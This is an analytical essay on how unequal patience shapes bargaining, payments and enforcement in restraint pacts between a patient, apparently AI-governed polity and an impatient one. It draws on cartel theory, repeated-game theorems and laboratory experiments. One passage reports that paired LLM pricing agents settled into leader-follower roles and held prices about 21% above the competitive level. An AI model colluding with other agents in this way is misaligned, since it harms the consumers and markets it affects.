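Haag and Lagunoff's partial restraint amounts to tolerance within the same year, which is why it can work at 0.2. It gives H exactly what the smallest workable payment would, but leaves A with 1.2 a year instead of 1.8. Tolerance may still have a political advantage, since voters who would reject an annual payment to a foreign government might accept their own government overlooking a few violations.

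### Letting the impatient side move first

Liu (2024), in *Collusive Price Leadership Among Firms with Different Discount Factors*, examines cartels whose members can announce prices one after another within the same period. A firm that announces first gains nothing by undercutting, because a later firm can see its price and beat it immediately, so it keeps to the agreement without a guaranteed share of the market. Only the firm that announces last is tempted to undercut, and this can be the most patient one.

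Liu picks out the equilibrium that maximises the product of the firms' discounted profits, a standard way of modelling a fair bargain. In this equilibrium, the impatient firms start with the largest share, gradually cede it to the more patient ones, and end up with nothing. With discount factors of 0.2 for H and 0.95 for A, H would take the whole market for two years and A would take it from then on. This reverses the long-run pattern found when the firms choose prices simultaneously, where H's share never drops below 80%.

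In the restraint game, the equivalent is the arrangement described earlier, in which H acts first each year, A responds before the year is out and H needs no payment. But H also loses its bargaining power, because its temptation to cheat is the only reason for A to pay it. H would keep holding back even if it had to pay A almost 2 a year, so an arrangement that saves A at least 1.2 a year could end with H paying A. A sensible H government might therefore refuse to move first without some guarantee about the payments.

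Roles of this kind can emerge without anyone assigning them. When Keppo and colleagues paired a model with 32 billion parameters and one with 14 billion, the larger model led on price and the smaller one followed. Their prices ended about 21% above the competitive level, almost as high as those of two equal agents. But both models were told to be patient, so this doesn't show that a short-sighted agent would accept either role.

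Like fast monitoring, moving first doesn't help against a decisive breach. Although a shop can match a rival's price the same afternoon, a state can't easily undo the launch of a fleet of self-copying mining machines.

### Where the comparison with cartels is weak

In Obara and Zincenko's model, firms can start a price war but can't destroy each other. Wiseman (2016) studies markets where a firm can keep its price at zero until it or its rival goes bankrupt, leaving a monopolist. Patient firms can't collude in such a market, because a permanent monopoly is worth a long price war to them.

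This is a serious problem for a pact that A has to pay for. Suppose A has an even chance of winning a war against H. It would get nothing while the war lasted, nothing if it lost and 5 a year for ever if it won. Even an instant war would be worth only 2.5 a year on average, so A would prefer a pact that gave it 3 a year with no payment to H. But if A has to pay H 1.2 a year, the pact is worth only 1.8, and A would prefer any war it expected to last less than about six years. The payment that keeps H loyal may give A a reason to go to war, and the more patient A is, the longer the war it would be willing to fight.

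The payment also depends on H's discount factor, which A can't observe. *Faking Patience with Tacit Collusion* (Parilina and Tampieri, 2022) studies a duopoly in which each firm's discount factor is private information. As the title suggests, the concern there is that a firm might pretend to be patient. A pact with payments instead gives H a reason to pretend to be impatient. A government with δ_H = 0.6 would keep the pact without payment, but it could collect 1.2 a year by behaving as if it were about to collapse. To avoid this, A might refuse to pay. If a breach ended the pact for good, refusing would give A an average of 3 with a patient H and 0.95 with an impatient one, compared with 1.8 from paying. A should therefore refuse whenever it thinks H is more than about 41% likely to be patient, though some pacts that payment could have saved would then end.

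The effect of paying a state also depends on who receives the money. In the running example, δ_H is as low as 0.2 because the leader may soon lose office. He may care little about a payment that makes the whole country slightly richer, while a payment to him personally is a bribe. His successor may also not feel bound by the deal. A firm's owners and managers can disagree too, but both measure their gains in money. States also care about security, territory and independence, which are harder to divide and to pay for.

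Even if a workable payment exists, the two sides may not agree on one. Andersson quotes a survey of cartels by Margaret Levenstein and Valerie Suslow, which found that bargaining problems were much more likely than secret cheating to undermine collusion. Bargaining problems ended about a quarter of the cartel episodes they studied.

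## What patience gains at the bargaining table

Any payment between 1.2 and 1.8 a year would sustain the pact in the running example, so A and H have to settle on a figure. The usual starting point for analysing this kind of bargaining is a game from Rubinstein's *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (1982). Two players have a pie to divide. One proposes a split, and the other accepts or rejects it. A player who rejects an offer makes the next proposal one period later. They alternate until one of them accepts, with no deadline, and the only drawback of rejecting an offer is the wait.

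Let x be the share that player 1 gets when it proposes, and y the share that player 2 gets when it proposes. Player 2 accepts any offer worth at least as much as waiting a period and getting y, which is worth δ₂y now. Player 1 therefore offers exactly that and keeps x = 1 − δ₂y. By the same reasoning y = 1 − δ₁x, and substituting gives

x = (1 − δ₂)/(1 − δ₁δ₂).

Rubinstein proved that this is the only possible division if neither player can make threats it wouldn't carry out. With δ_A = 0.95 and δ_H = 0.2, A gets about 99% of the pie if it proposes first and 94% if H does. Waiting a year for a share reduces its value by four fifths for H, but by only a twentieth for A. If the two can exchange offers every few days, it hardly matters who begins, and A gets about 97%.

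This result still holds under present bias. *Time Preferences and Bargaining* (Schweighofer-Kodritsch, 2017) shows that present-biased players who know their own bias still reach a unique and immediate agreement, which depends only on how much they discount the first period of delay. A government with δ = 0.75 and β = 0.5 would bargain over a one-off prize as if its discount factor were 0.375. Over a yearly stream of benefits, it would bargain as if its discount factor were 0.6, because it loses only the first year's share by waiting.

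Delay can occur with the opposite bias, when a player minds a delay that starts in the near future more than one that starts now. A government that needs a deal signed before an election six months away might have such preferences, since it loses little by waiting the first few months. When a player has this bias, Schweighofer-Kodritsch finds equilibria in which the two sides raise their offers gradually and settle late.

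### What there is to bargain over

Rubinstein's formula gives A at least 94% of the pie, whereas the earlier finding was that A must pay H. The results differ because Rubinstein's players divide the pie once and neither can go back on the deal. If an outside enforcer could hold A and H to a pact in the same way, A would take between 3.75 and 3.95 of the 4 a year that the pair gains from mutual restraint over mutual grabbing. H would pay A nearly 2 a year and end up barely better off than without a pact.

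Without the enforcer, H would sign this deal and then grab, because a breach is worth 4.2 a year to it. H's minimum payoff must be set aside before the bargaining starts, and only the 0.6 a year above the two sides' minimum payoffs is open to negotiation. Andersson builds this into Rubinstein's game by letting the firms in a cartel propose only market shares that both would keep to. With A's and H's discount factors, when A proposes first it offers H exactly the 80% H needs and keeps 20%. If H proposes first, A gets 19%, because it could reject the offer and get its 20% a year later.

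The same method works in the restraint game if both sides grab while they negotiate. If A proposes, it offers the smallest workable payment, 1.2, and gets 1.8 a year while H gets 4.2. If H proposes, it can ask for about 1.24, because A would rather pay that than lose a year of cooperation. A therefore gets more than 90% of the 0.6 through its bargaining power, but this is small compared with the roughly 3 a year that H gains from being unable to keep a promise.

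A may still value its smaller share more than H values its larger one. In Andersson's thesis, *Bargaining and Communication in Games* (2008), the least patient firm can have the largest market share, but the most patient firm always earns the highest profit. With the shares above, a permanent 20% is worth as much to A as four years of the whole market, while a permanent 80% is worth as much to H as one year of it.

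The split of 1.8 and 4.2 also depends on what the two sides do while they talk. In *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model* (1995), Busch and Wen let the players play a game in every period without an agreement, and find that several equilibria can then exist. Andersson shows that their condition for a single equilibrium holds in his price war. It fails in the restraint game, because one side might hold back alone during the talks in return for better terms later. A side that holds back alone loses 1 that year. Terms better by about 0.05 a year would make up for this loss for A, but H would need 4 a year, far more than is available. The extra equilibria would therefore tend to favour H.

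### How H's share changes with its patience

If A proposes, H gets the larger of its minimum payoff and its share under Rubinstein's formula. The table applies this to the restraint game with δ_A = 0.95 and payments allowed in either direction.

| H's discount factor | H's minimum payoff | H's total from bargaining power alone | H's actual total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4.2 | 1.05 | 4.2 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 1.19 | 3 |
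| 0.75 | 2 | 1.52 | 2 |
| 0.82 | 1.72 | 1.74 | 1.74 |
| 0.9 | 1.4 | 2.24 | 2.24 |
| 0.95 | 1.2 | 2.95 | 2.95 |

H does worst when it is moderately patient. At a patience of 0.75, the level measured in experiments on people, it is patient enough to keep the pact even while paying A 1 a year, but too impatient to hold out for better terms. A government about to collapse gets more than twice as much. *On the role of patience in collusive Bertrand duopolies* (Andersson, 2008) reports the equivalent result for cartels, where the least patient firm's market share does not consistently rise or fall as it becomes more patient.

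The more patient A is, the more patient H must be to get anything beyond its minimum. H's discount factor must reach about 0.82 when δ_A = 0.95, and about 0.91 when δ_A = 0.99.

Harrington (1989), in *Collusion among asymmetric firms*, found a more favourable result for moderately patient players. As Andersson describes the model, Harrington used the Nash bargaining solution, which picks the division that maximises the product of the two sides' gains from agreeing, and allowed only divisions that both firms would keep to. If prices and market shares stay constant, a firm's total discounted profit is its yearly profit divided by 1 − δ, where δ is its discount factor. Dividing by a constant does not change which division maximises the product, so the discount factors affect the outcome only if a firm would not keep to that division. In a two-firm cartel, the firms split the market equally whenever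 both discount factors are above 0.5.

Andersson finds this surprising, since there is no obvious reason why unequal firms should get equal shares, and argues that the bargaining itself should reflect their patience. In the running example, Harrington's method and Andersson's both give H 4.2 and A 1.8, because an equal split would leave H short of its minimum. At δ_H = 0.75, H gets 3 a year under Harrington's method but 2 under Andersson's.

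Which of them is closer to the truth probably depends on whether the negotiators mainly fear delay or also fear that the talks will collapse for good. Andersson's result depends on delay being the main harm from disagreement. A risk of permanent collapse affects patient and impatient sides alike, so it makes the division more equal. If offers came in quick succession and the talks had a 25% chance of collapsing each year, A's share of an enforceable pie would fall from 97% to about 85%.

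### Patience as an obstacle to agreement

Political scientists have often treated a long shadow of the future, meaning that states expect and care about later dealings, as good for cooperation between states. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, argues that it can both help and hinder cooperation. States first have to choose one treaty among the many that would leave all of them better off, and then enforce it. A long shadow of the future makes enforcement easier. But a state that expects to live with the terms for decades also has more reason to hold out for good ones, so the agreement may come late or never. Fearon suggests that this explains the early Cold War arms competition better than the older theory does.

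In the restraint game, two polities that both have a discount factor of 0.95 could keep any pact that gave each at least 1.2 of the 6 a year. Either would accept up to 57 years of mutual grabbing to get the best of these pacts for itself instead of the worst. Rubinstein's players avoid such a stand-off because each knows exactly how long the other would wait. Fearon points out that real negotiators are usually unsure of the other side's bottom line, which leaves room for bluffing.

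A would wait up to 27 years to move from its worst workable pact to its best, and H about six weeks. If both sides know this, bargaining should be short. Two patient states would struggle to agree on a pact but would have little trouble keeping it, while A and H could agree quickly but would need payments to keep their pact.

A's 27 years also rest on the assumption that mutual grabbing does no lasting harm. If the sides were grabbing territory in space or deploying something nobody could withdraw, little might be left to protect by the time they signed an agreement. If A cared about this, it would settle sooner and on worse terms.

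Fearon separates talks about new benefits from attempts to renegotiate an existing arrangement, in which one side threatens to stop cooperating unless the terms improve. Andersson's firms can't renegotiate, but H could. Suppose a secure government with a discount factor of 0.75 agrees to 2 a year, and a weak successor with a discount factor of 0.2 takes over. The new government needs at least 4.2 a year to stay, so its threat to leave is credible, and A has to raise H's income by 2.2 a year or lose the pact. When H becomes stable again, A has the stronger bargaining position. Terms fixed for a century would probably fail the first time a weak government took office, so the pact would need a way to adjust them.

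### Hiding one's patience

All this assumes that A knows how patient H is. H may be tempted to seem less patient than it is to get a payment, but bargaining also gives it a reason to seem more patient. A moderately patient H does worst when A knows the truth. With a discount factor of 0.75, for example, H gets 2 a year if A knows this, 4.2 if A believes the factor is 0.2, and 2.95 if A believes H is as patient as A.

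Parilina and Tampieri study only the temptation to seem patient. Their two firms face a market that switches at random between normal times, when undercutting gains little, and booms, when it gains a lot. Suppose that undercutting adds 20% of the cooperative profit in normal times and 100% in a boom, and that each is equally likely. Under their formulas, a firm with a discount factor above 0.5 can always cooperate, one below about 0.29 never does, and one in between cooperates only in normal times. The firm in between can therefore behave like a patient one until a boom arrives and then cheat a rival that trusted it.

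Patient firms foresee this. A strong belief that the other firm is patient can therefore prevent or delay full cooperation, because trust makes the deception profitable. Parilina and Tampieri contrast their model with an earlier one by Harrington and Zhao (2012), in which discount factors are also hidden but the market never changes. In that model, the longer firms go without cooperating, the less likely they are ever to start.

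Payments remove most of the gain from faking patience. If an H with a discount factor of 0.2 passes for patient and then grabs in the first year, it averages 4.2 a year, the same as it gets by admitting its impatience. A could make honesty strictly better by paying slightly more than 1.2. Such a small increase won't stop a patient H from faking impatience, because A would have to give it about as much for telling the truth as it could get by lying.

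A could try to judge H's patience from its causes instead of from H's behaviour. Outsiders can estimate a leader's chances of staying in office from polls, coups and election dates, and they can see slow detection just as easily. But this gives H a reason to make its impatience real. The payment H needs shrinks as A responds faster, so H would lose about 1 a year if it let in inspectors who halved A's response time. H may therefore resist monitoring that would reduce the payment needed to keep the pact, even if it never intends to cheat.

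### What happens when people bargain

Evidence that patience helps real negotiators was thin until recently. In a 2001 experiment by Paola Manzini, people learned their opponent's measured discount factor before making an offer and took almost no notice of it. In *Patience Is Power* (2024), Kim, Lim and Schweighofer-Kodritsch had 348 students at the University of California, Irvine, divide $50 under Rubinstein's rules. They assigned the students different costs of delay instead of measuring their patience.

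The students did all their bargaining in one sitting, but each rejected offer delayed the eventual payment, by a week for some players and a month for others. Both players knew both delays. After every rejection, there was also a 25% chance that the game would end with nothing for either player. Each student played ten games and was paid for one of them.

Players with the weekly delay demanded an average of 54.1% in opening offers to players with the monthly delay, and players with the monthly delay demanded 52.1%. Over the last five games the gap widened to 54.7% against 51.5%. The difference is statistically strong but small, and about half of all opening offers were equal splits.

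The experiment created only a small difference in patience, so the small gap is only weak evidence against the theory. If the students had a yearly discount factor of 0.75 and cared only about money, Rubinstein's formula predicts demands of about 59% and 56% for the two groups. Kim and colleagues found a gap close to the predicted 3 points, although both groups asked for less than predicted. A yearly discount factor of 0.95 against 0.2 is far outside the range they tested.

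Two variations suggest that the prospect of immediate money made players more impatient. When Kim and colleagues delayed all payments by another week, both groups demanded 53.2% on average and the advantage mostly vanished. When both players faced weekly delays but only one had the extra week, that player demanded more, 53.3% against 51.9%. Present bias predicts this difference, because a player who could have the money today is in more of a hurry to accept, while constant discounting predicts no difference. By analogy, H's leaders would bargain worst over benefits that they could announce the same week.

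Kim and colleagues also measured the natural patience of some of the students, and it was barely related to how they bargained. Their bargaining depended on the difference in delay that both players could see. This suggests that A's and H's beliefs about each other's patience could matter at least as much as how patient they are, which makes hidden discount factors a more serious problem.

*An Experimental Test of Rubinstein's Bargaining Model* studied players with unequal discount factors and also found that learning and fairness, as well as rational calculation, shaped the outcome.

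The closest evidence on bargaining between people and an AI system is *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?* (Fu, Hanaki and Wang, 2026), a University of Osaka experiment in which 78 participants bargained over 100 points in a game with at most three offers. The first mover had a discount factor of 0.6 and the other player 0.4. A third of the participants bargained with other people, a third with an agent built on GPT-5.4, and a third with the same agent under a rule that its earnings might go to another participant.

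Players who cared only about points would settle at once, with the first mover offering 16 of the 100 points. The first mover also makes the last offer, in the third stage, and could then take all 100 points, which are worth as much to it as 60 points in the second stage. The other player would therefore have to offer it 60 in the second stage and keep 40, which are worth 16 to the other player in the first stage.

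Almost nobody offered so little. People offered an average of 41.7 points to other people and 38.2 to the AI agent. The agent offered 40 in 253 of the 260 games in which it moved first. When it rejected a person's opening offer, its counteroffer gave the person more than 58 points on average. In 40 of 41 such cases, the share it asked for was worth less to it, after discounting, than the offer it had just refused.

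People accepted about 86% of the agent's offers below 50 when its earnings went to nobody, and 98% when they might go to another participant. Offers below 50 made by people had an acceptance rate of 85%, about the same as the agent's in the first case. States differ greatly from participants in a laboratory in Osaka, but if the result carries over, humans might concede more to an AI-governed state whose gains also went to people.

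The Osaka experiment shows little about patience itself. Fu and colleagues kept the discount factors at 0.6 and 0.4 throughout and assigned them by role, not by kind of player. The more patient player always moved first and could also make the final offer, so there is no way to tell which of these advantages produced a given result. Players also never had to wait, since delay only reduced the number of points. The experiment does show that a capable model in the stronger position won't necessarily press its advantage, at least with a simple prompt and no instruction to be ruthless.

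In both experiments, players received whatever they had agreed to, so nobody could break a deal after accepting it. The experiments therefore test how patience affects bargaining, but leave out the incentive constraint that limits what A can take from H. In the running example, the equal split that many of the students proposed would give H 3 a year, less than the 4.2 it needs to keep to the treaty. A and H could both think these terms fair and sign, and H could still break the treaty within the year.

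## Trading early gains for later ones

In most of the arrangements so far, each side's payoff is the same every year, even though A and H value the same year differently. The first year makes up 80% of H's average discounted payoff but only 5% of A's. H would therefore give up a lot in later years for a good first year, and A would lose little by providing one.

Lehrer and Pauzner (1999), in *Repeated Games with Differential Time Preferences*, worked out the theory of such trades for two players. Suppose that in the restraint game H grabs and A holds back in the first year, and they swap roles every year after that. H averages 0.8 × 5 = 4 and A averages 0.95 × 5 = 4.75. Both prefer this to the 3 a year each would get from mutual restraint, even though together they produce only 5 a year instead of 6.

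This can't happen when both sides are equally patient, because they put the same weight on each year and their combined average can't exceed 6, the most they can produce in a single year. Lehrer and Pauzner show that when patience is unequal, the range of feasible payoffs is typically larger than in the single-round game. This requires no extra resources, because each side's average gives most weight to the years in which that side does well.

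### Why many of these trades fail

H would not keep its side of this bargain. From the second year on, it gets 0 by holding back alone but could get at least 1 by grabbing. It therefore breaks the deal as soon as its turn is over, and A, expecting this, never starts. Making H more patient doesn't help, because a payoff of 0 in every later year averages 0 at any discount factor. Lehrer and Pauzner conclude that many trades that look acceptable to both players at first are unsustainable "no matter how patient the players are".

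Some trades are still possible. Sugaya (2015) gives the condition in *Characterizing the limit set of perfect and public equilibrium payoffs*. At every date, the rest of the plan must be worth at least as much to each player as the worst the others could force on it, which is 1 a year in the restraint game. Lehrer and Pauzner show that when two players can see each other's moves, equilibria can reach essentially all the payoffs that meet this condition, and no others, as both discount factors approach 1 and the ratio between the players' discount rates stays fixed.

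Shortening the periods is one way to approach that limit. If the polities could observe and respond to each other every week, H's yearly factor of 0.2 would become a weekly factor of 0.97, and A's 0.95 would become 0.999. H would still discount about 31 times as fast as A. The threat of permanent mutual grabbing after any breach would then sustain the following plan. H grabs for the first year while A holds back. After that, H holds back every week and A grabs in three weeks out of five. H then gets about 1.2 a year, slightly more than from mutual grabbing, so it keeps to the plan. Over the whole plan, H averages about 4.2 and A about 4.0.

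The plan would fail with yearly responses, because at a discount factor of 0.2 no later reward in the game gives H a clear reason to hold back. Even the weekly version may be good only for a leader who expects to lose office soon. A citizen with a discount factor of 0.75 would value the plan at a little over 2 a year, compared with 3 for mutual restraint.

A bigger problem is that somebody grabs throughout the first year and in three weeks out of five after that. If the purpose of the pact is to leave the solar system's resources alone, taking turns to seize them defeats it. The two sides would have to hold back throughout and trade something else, such as the size of the yearly payment. Suppose A has agreed to pay 1.5 every year, so that H gets 4.5 and A gets 1.5. If A instead paid 3 at the end of the first year and 1.2 in every later year, both would do better, with H averaging 5.64 and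 A 1.71.

A can't lower the later payments below 1.2, however generous it was at the start. H's minimum payoff is still 4.2 in the second year, and the money it has already received gives it no reason to stay.

### How much the patient side can gain

There is also a limit to what A can get from any such plan. *Repeated Games Without Public Randomization* (Dasgupta and Ghosh, 2019) proves a general version of this result, later published as part of *Self-accessibility and repeated games with asymmetric discounting* (2022). The argument carries over to the restraint game. If we recalculate H's average under any plan it is willing to keep, using A's discount factor, the new average is at least 1, because the plan never leaves H with less than 1 a year from any date onward. Both averages now weight the years in the same way, so together they must be a mixture of the outcomes possible in a single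 year. In any such mixture that gives H at least 1, A can get at most about 4.33, which it gets if H always holds back and A grabs two thirds of the time.

As long as A is the more patient side, it can therefore never average the 4.75 of the original bargain, whatever the discount factors. H can come close to 5, the most it can get in any year, because its good years come first and it cares little about later years.

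Dasgupta and Ghosh use an asymmetric prisoner's dilemma in which one player can get at most 9 in a round and the other at most 7. If an enforceable contract held them to a plan, and their patience differed by the right amount, they could average close to 9 and 7 at the same time. Without one, if the impatient player gets close to 9 in equilibrium, the patient player gets no more than 5.4.

In another example, three players each choose between a right and a wrong answer. If exactly one player picks the right answer, that player gets 2 and the others lose half a point each. Otherwise everyone gets 0. The three players' combined payoff in a single round can't exceed 1. If they differ enough in patience, however, the least patient can average almost 2, the next almost 1.5 and the most patient almost 1. The players take their gains in order, from least to most patient. The last player must take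 its gains while the others still need a reason to keep cooperating, so it can take less.

### From a theorem to a treaty

Lehrer and Pauzner's players can coordinate on a shared random signal, which lets them randomize jointly over outcomes. Dasgupta and Ghosh do without the signal and describe strategies that reach given target payoffs. Play starts in a temporary phase, when the average payoffs still to come lie outside the range possible in the single-round game, and then moves to a permanent phase, when they lie inside it. If someone cheats during the temporary phase, the others punish the cheater and then resume the schedule where it was interrupted. The punishers are rewarded, but only in the permanent phase.

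This suits a treaty better than grim trigger does. A published timetable needs no random draws, and one breach doesn't end the pact. H also couldn't collect the early gains a second time by cheating and restarting the timetable. But the proof requires players patient enough for the punishment to deter them, so the same doubts about H apply.

Members of a pact with many members also need a way to reward those who punish a cheat without rewarding the cheat. This is impossible if a punisher and the cheat want the same things at the same times. Chen and Takahashi (2012), in *A folk theorem for repeated games with unequal discounting*, extend the theory to any number of players, provided no two have equivalent preferences over whole streams of payoffs. Differences in patience can help to satisfy this condition. If a human-governed and an AI-governed polity had the same interests every year, a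 late reward would still be worth far more to the AI-governed one. Human-governed polities with the same interests and the same impatience would not meet the condition.

Sugaya extends the theory to noisy monitoring. The signals must indicate, at least statistically, which side is more likely to have cheated, unlike those in the example from Cavounidis and colleagues. The pact can then shift future benefits from the suspect to the other side, so nobody has to destroy anything. As the players become more patient, equilibria can reach the same range of payoffs as under perfect monitoring. For an agreement about secret programmes, inspections that attribute a breach are therefore much more useful than inspections that only detect one.

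The length of a pact also matters. According to *On the feasible payoff set of two‐player repeated games with unequal discounting* (2013), two players can generally reach a wider range of payoffs over a longer horizon because they have more dates to trade between. A twenty-year treaty would offer A less to wait for than an open-ended one, and its known final year would cause separate problems.

Negotiators might find the range hard to work with, though. Salonen and Vartiainen show that for many pairs of unequal discount factors the feasible payoffs are isolated points with gaps between them, and remark that it is not obvious how anyone would bargain over such a set. Finely divisible payments between the sides would presumably fill most of the gaps.

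### Do people make such trades?

To carry out these plans, the players have to notice that the two sides value time differently, agree on a date to switch and, on the patient side, trust that the switch will happen. Agranov, Kim and Yariv (2024), in *Coordination with Differential Time Preferences*, tested whether people can do this, with 204 participants in 18 sessions at Princeton. They knew of no earlier experiment in which players with openly different time preferences played a repeated game.

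Two players each chose between two actions. If their choices matched in one way, the first player got 1 point and the second got 6. If they matched in the other way, the scores were reversed, so each player preferred a different match. If their choices didn't match, both got nothing.

To make some players less patient than others, Agranov and colleagues gave each player a separate chance of continuing after every round. Players with a 30% chance almost never earned anything from round 5 onwards, so they had good reason to act as if their discount factor were 0.3. The four groups paired players with chances of 30% and 30%, 90% and 90%, 40% and 30%, and 90% and 30%. Each participant stayed in one group.

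Players made choices in blocks of 12 rounds and found out only at the end of a block whether and when their own participation had stopped. They played ten repeated games with randomly chosen partners and could chat freely before each one. Each point was worth 7.5 cents. The results below come from the last five games, after players had had time to learn.

### When to switch

Agranov and colleagues call a plan efficient if it maximises the sum of the two players' average discounted payoffs. A player with discount factor δ puts a weight of (1 − δ)δᵗ⁻¹ on round t, so the 6 points should go in each round to whoever puts more weight on it. With discount factors of 0.3 and 0.9, the weights are:

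| Round | Impatient player (0.3) | Patient player (0.9) | Who should get 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.700 | 0.100 | Impatient |
| 2 | 0.210 | 0.090 | Impatient |
| 3 | 0.063 | 0.081 | Patient |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.073 | Patient |

The impatient player puts 7 times as much weight on the first round as the patient player does, and this ratio falls by a factor of 3 each round. It drops below 1 in round 3, so the larger payoff should switch from the impatient player to the patient one after round 2. The impatient player's discounted average payoff is then 5.55 and the patient player's is 5.05, for a total of 10.6, compared with 7 for any plan between equally patient players. With discount factors of 0.4 and 0.3, the switch should come after round 1.

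For A and H, the ratio starts at 16 and falls by a factor of 4.75 each year, so the switch would also come after the second year. In Liu's model of price leadership, H held the whole market for two years as well, although Liu chose the plan by a different criterion.

### What the players did

Most pairs either took turns or traded over time. In a trade over time, one player got the 6 for the first few rounds and the other got it in all later rounds.

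| Chances of continuing | Participants | Took turns | Traded over time | Did something else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% and 30% | 42 | 53% | 19% | 28% |
| 90% and 90% | 46 | 91% | 0% | 9% |
| 40% and 30% | 56 | 39% | 22% | 39% |
| 90% and 30% | 60 | 1% | 93% | 6% |

When the gap in patience was wide, almost every conversation ended in agreement, and 96% of them set out a trade over time. The pairs who traded this way gave the impatient player the 6 for two rounds in 29% of cases and for three rounds in 70%.

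A small gap in patience also helped by giving players an obvious way to settle who should go first. When both had a 30% chance of continuing, each badly wanted the first 6, and 10% of conversations ended without a deal. When the chances were 40% and 30%, over 99% ended in agreement, and players failed to coordinate significantly less often. The less patient player usually went first, though many pairs alternated afterwards.

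Most pairs with a wide gap gave the impatient player three rounds, which is a little odd because two were efficient. By the measure that Agranov and colleagues use, the third round hardly matters, since it lowers the total from 10.6 to about 10.5. But it was a bad trade in money, because the patient player gave up about 30 cents in expectation and the impatient one gained about 3. There is little evidence that generosity explains this. Fewer than 5% of participants in this group mentioned fairness when they described their choices, and their measured altruism predicted little. Perhaps participants wanted to be sure that the impatient player's turn was over before they switched.

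### Nobody had much reason to cheat

The experiment is good evidence that people can find and agree on an efficient trade over time, but much weaker evidence that the impatient side would keep a pact like the one between A and H.

Once the pair has switched, the impatient player gets 1 point a round for going along and 0 for refusing. Both ways of coordinating are equilibria of a single round, so a player can't gain in that round by departing from the plan. In the restraint game, by contrast, H gains 2 points by grabbing if A holds back and 1 point if A grabs too.

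Some trust was still necessary, because the impatient player could have refused to switch and dared the other to give in, which a partner facing 0 points might have done. In the groups where at least one player had a 90% chance of continuing and most pairs settled on a plan, Agranov and colleagues saw no departures from the agreed turn-taking or trade over time. But a player with a 30% chance of continuing had only a 9% chance of still earning points in round 3, and so had very little to gain by holding out.

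In each of the other two groups, seven pairs agreed to alternate, and then one player broke the agreement within two rounds. In 11 of these 14 cases, the partner responded in the next round by insisting on the 6 for itself. These numbers are small, but they suggest that agreements are less secure when both sides are impatient.

The game also did not test Lehrer and Pauzner's negative result. A hostile opponent could hold a player to an average of 6/7 of a point per round, and the impatient player got 1 per round after the switch. Staying with the plan was therefore never worse for that player than permanent punishment, so the plan remained sustainable to the end. In the original bargain, H can be held to 1 and gets 0 after the switch.

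The chat probably contributed a lot. In at least 90% of the cases where pairs took turns or traded over time, they had discussed doing so beforehand. States can talk too, so including a chat isn't unrealistic. But while talk is enough to solve a coordination problem, since both players want to do what they agreed, it may not be enough when one of them would rather cheat. Andres (2024), in *Equilibrium selection in infinitely repeated games with communication*, proposes a new threshold of patience for a prisoner's dilemma in which players talk before play. The threshold helped predict cooperation in the laboratory, which suggests that patience still matters after people have talked.

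Experiments in which players have a real temptation to defect have so far not tested whether they will trade early gains for later ones. In *The Effects of Time Preferences on Cooperation*, Kim (2023) had people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in one sitting and spread the payments over weeks or months to vary how much they discounted. This tests whether patience supports cooperation, not whether an impatient player will repay a patient one for an early gain. The AI agents that Keppo and colleagues studied differed in patience and could profit from undercutting each other, but they could not compensate one another.

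No published experiment seems to combine unequal patience, a temptation to break the deal and a chance to agree on who gains first. The Princeton game would combine all three if either player could leave at any time, ending the game and giving both players 2 points in every remaining round. The impatient player would then gain by leaving as soon as its turn was over, because staying would give it only 1 point a round. A patient player who foresaw this would refuse to let it go first. If the pair could divide the 7 points as they liked, the trade could still work, but the impatient player would need at least 2 points in every later round, leaving the patient one with at most 5 instead of 6.

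## Why early concessions buy little restraint by themselves

Since H cares so much about this year, the obvious way for A to win its cooperation is to give it a lot at the start, such as a large grant or a package of technology on the day they sign. A proof in *Motivating Effort with Information about Future Rewards* (2021) supports this. It concerns a principal, the party that pays, and an agent, the party that does the work. If the agent is less patient and the principal owes it rewards of a fixed present value, the principal does best to pay everything upfront. Paying upfront would save A a lot. A reward worth 10 to H costs A 10 today. To please H equally next year, A would have to pay 50, which has a present value of 47.5 at A's discount factor.

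The proof covers only when to pay a reward of fixed size. To keep H in the pact, A must also give H a reason each year not to grab. H keeps the money it has already received whether or not it grabs, so it compares only what it can still get from each choice. A therefore has to balance H's preference for early payment against the need to leave enough for later to deter a grab.

### The case for paying late

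Economists call the postponing of rewards back-loading. *The Time Structure of Self-Enforcing Agreements* (Ray 2002) proves a very general result about it. In the model, a principal can refuse to deal with an agent at the start of any period but must honour the terms for the current one, while the agent can break them at any time. Both have the same discount factor, which is low enough for the temptation to cheat to matter. Every efficient agreement reaches, after a finite number of periods, the terms that are best for the agent. The principal's bargaining power affects only what happens before then.

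Suppose payments are in money and the principal still expects to profit from later periods. It could take a little from the agent now and return it later with interest. The agent would be no worse off but would have more to lose by cheating in the meantime, so the two could agree on something more ambitious. They can repeat this until the principal has no future profits left to give away.

In one of Ray's examples, a lender advances money every year to a borrower who may refuse to repay. As an illustration, suppose that a loan of L produces 20√L, the lender pays no interest on its funds, both sides have a discount factor of 0.4, and a borrower who defaults gets nothing afterwards. The most productive loan would be 100, but the borrower would default and keep the proceeds. If the lender has all the bargaining power, its best contract lends about 8 in the first year, 51 in the second and 64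 in every year after that. The borrower hands over everything it produces in the first year because it expects to keep 96 of the 160 it produces each year from the third year on.

The same pattern appears between companies and governments. *Foreign Direct Investment and the Risk of Expropriation* (Thomas and Worrall, 1994) models a company investing in a country whose government could seize the investment. The government would gain in the short term by seizing it, but good relations attract more investment later. The company's expected returns decline over time, consistent with Raymond Vernon's earlier idea of the "obsolescing bargain", in which a company's position weakens once it has invested. *Dynamic Relational Contracts under Complete Information* (Thomas and Worrall, 2014) describes deferred payment as a "growing carrot", which can grow only so fast because the other side's income can't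 fall below zero while it waits.

A pact between A and H on this model would give H little at first and become steadily more generous. But delaying payments costs A nothing in present value only if both sides discount at the same rate. H would then accept a larger payment next year that is worth the same to A as the smaller one today. With an H this impatient, delay is expensive. If A skipped its first payment of 1.2, it would have to add 6 to the second.

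Ray also points out that as the terms move in the agent's favour, the principal may want to replace the agent or reopen the bargain. If the principal could apply the same bargaining power in every period, the terms would never improve and the promise of better ones would be worthless.

### Why the best contract can swing back and forth

*Impatience versus Incentives* (Opp and Zhu, 2015) studies contracts in which the agent is less patient than the principal. It finds that the best contracts generically oscillate between favouring the principal and favouring the agent, even though the model has no uncertainty. An earlier version, *Impatience vs. incentives* (2014), explains that impatience pushes the long-run terms towards the more patient side, while incentives push them towards the agent.

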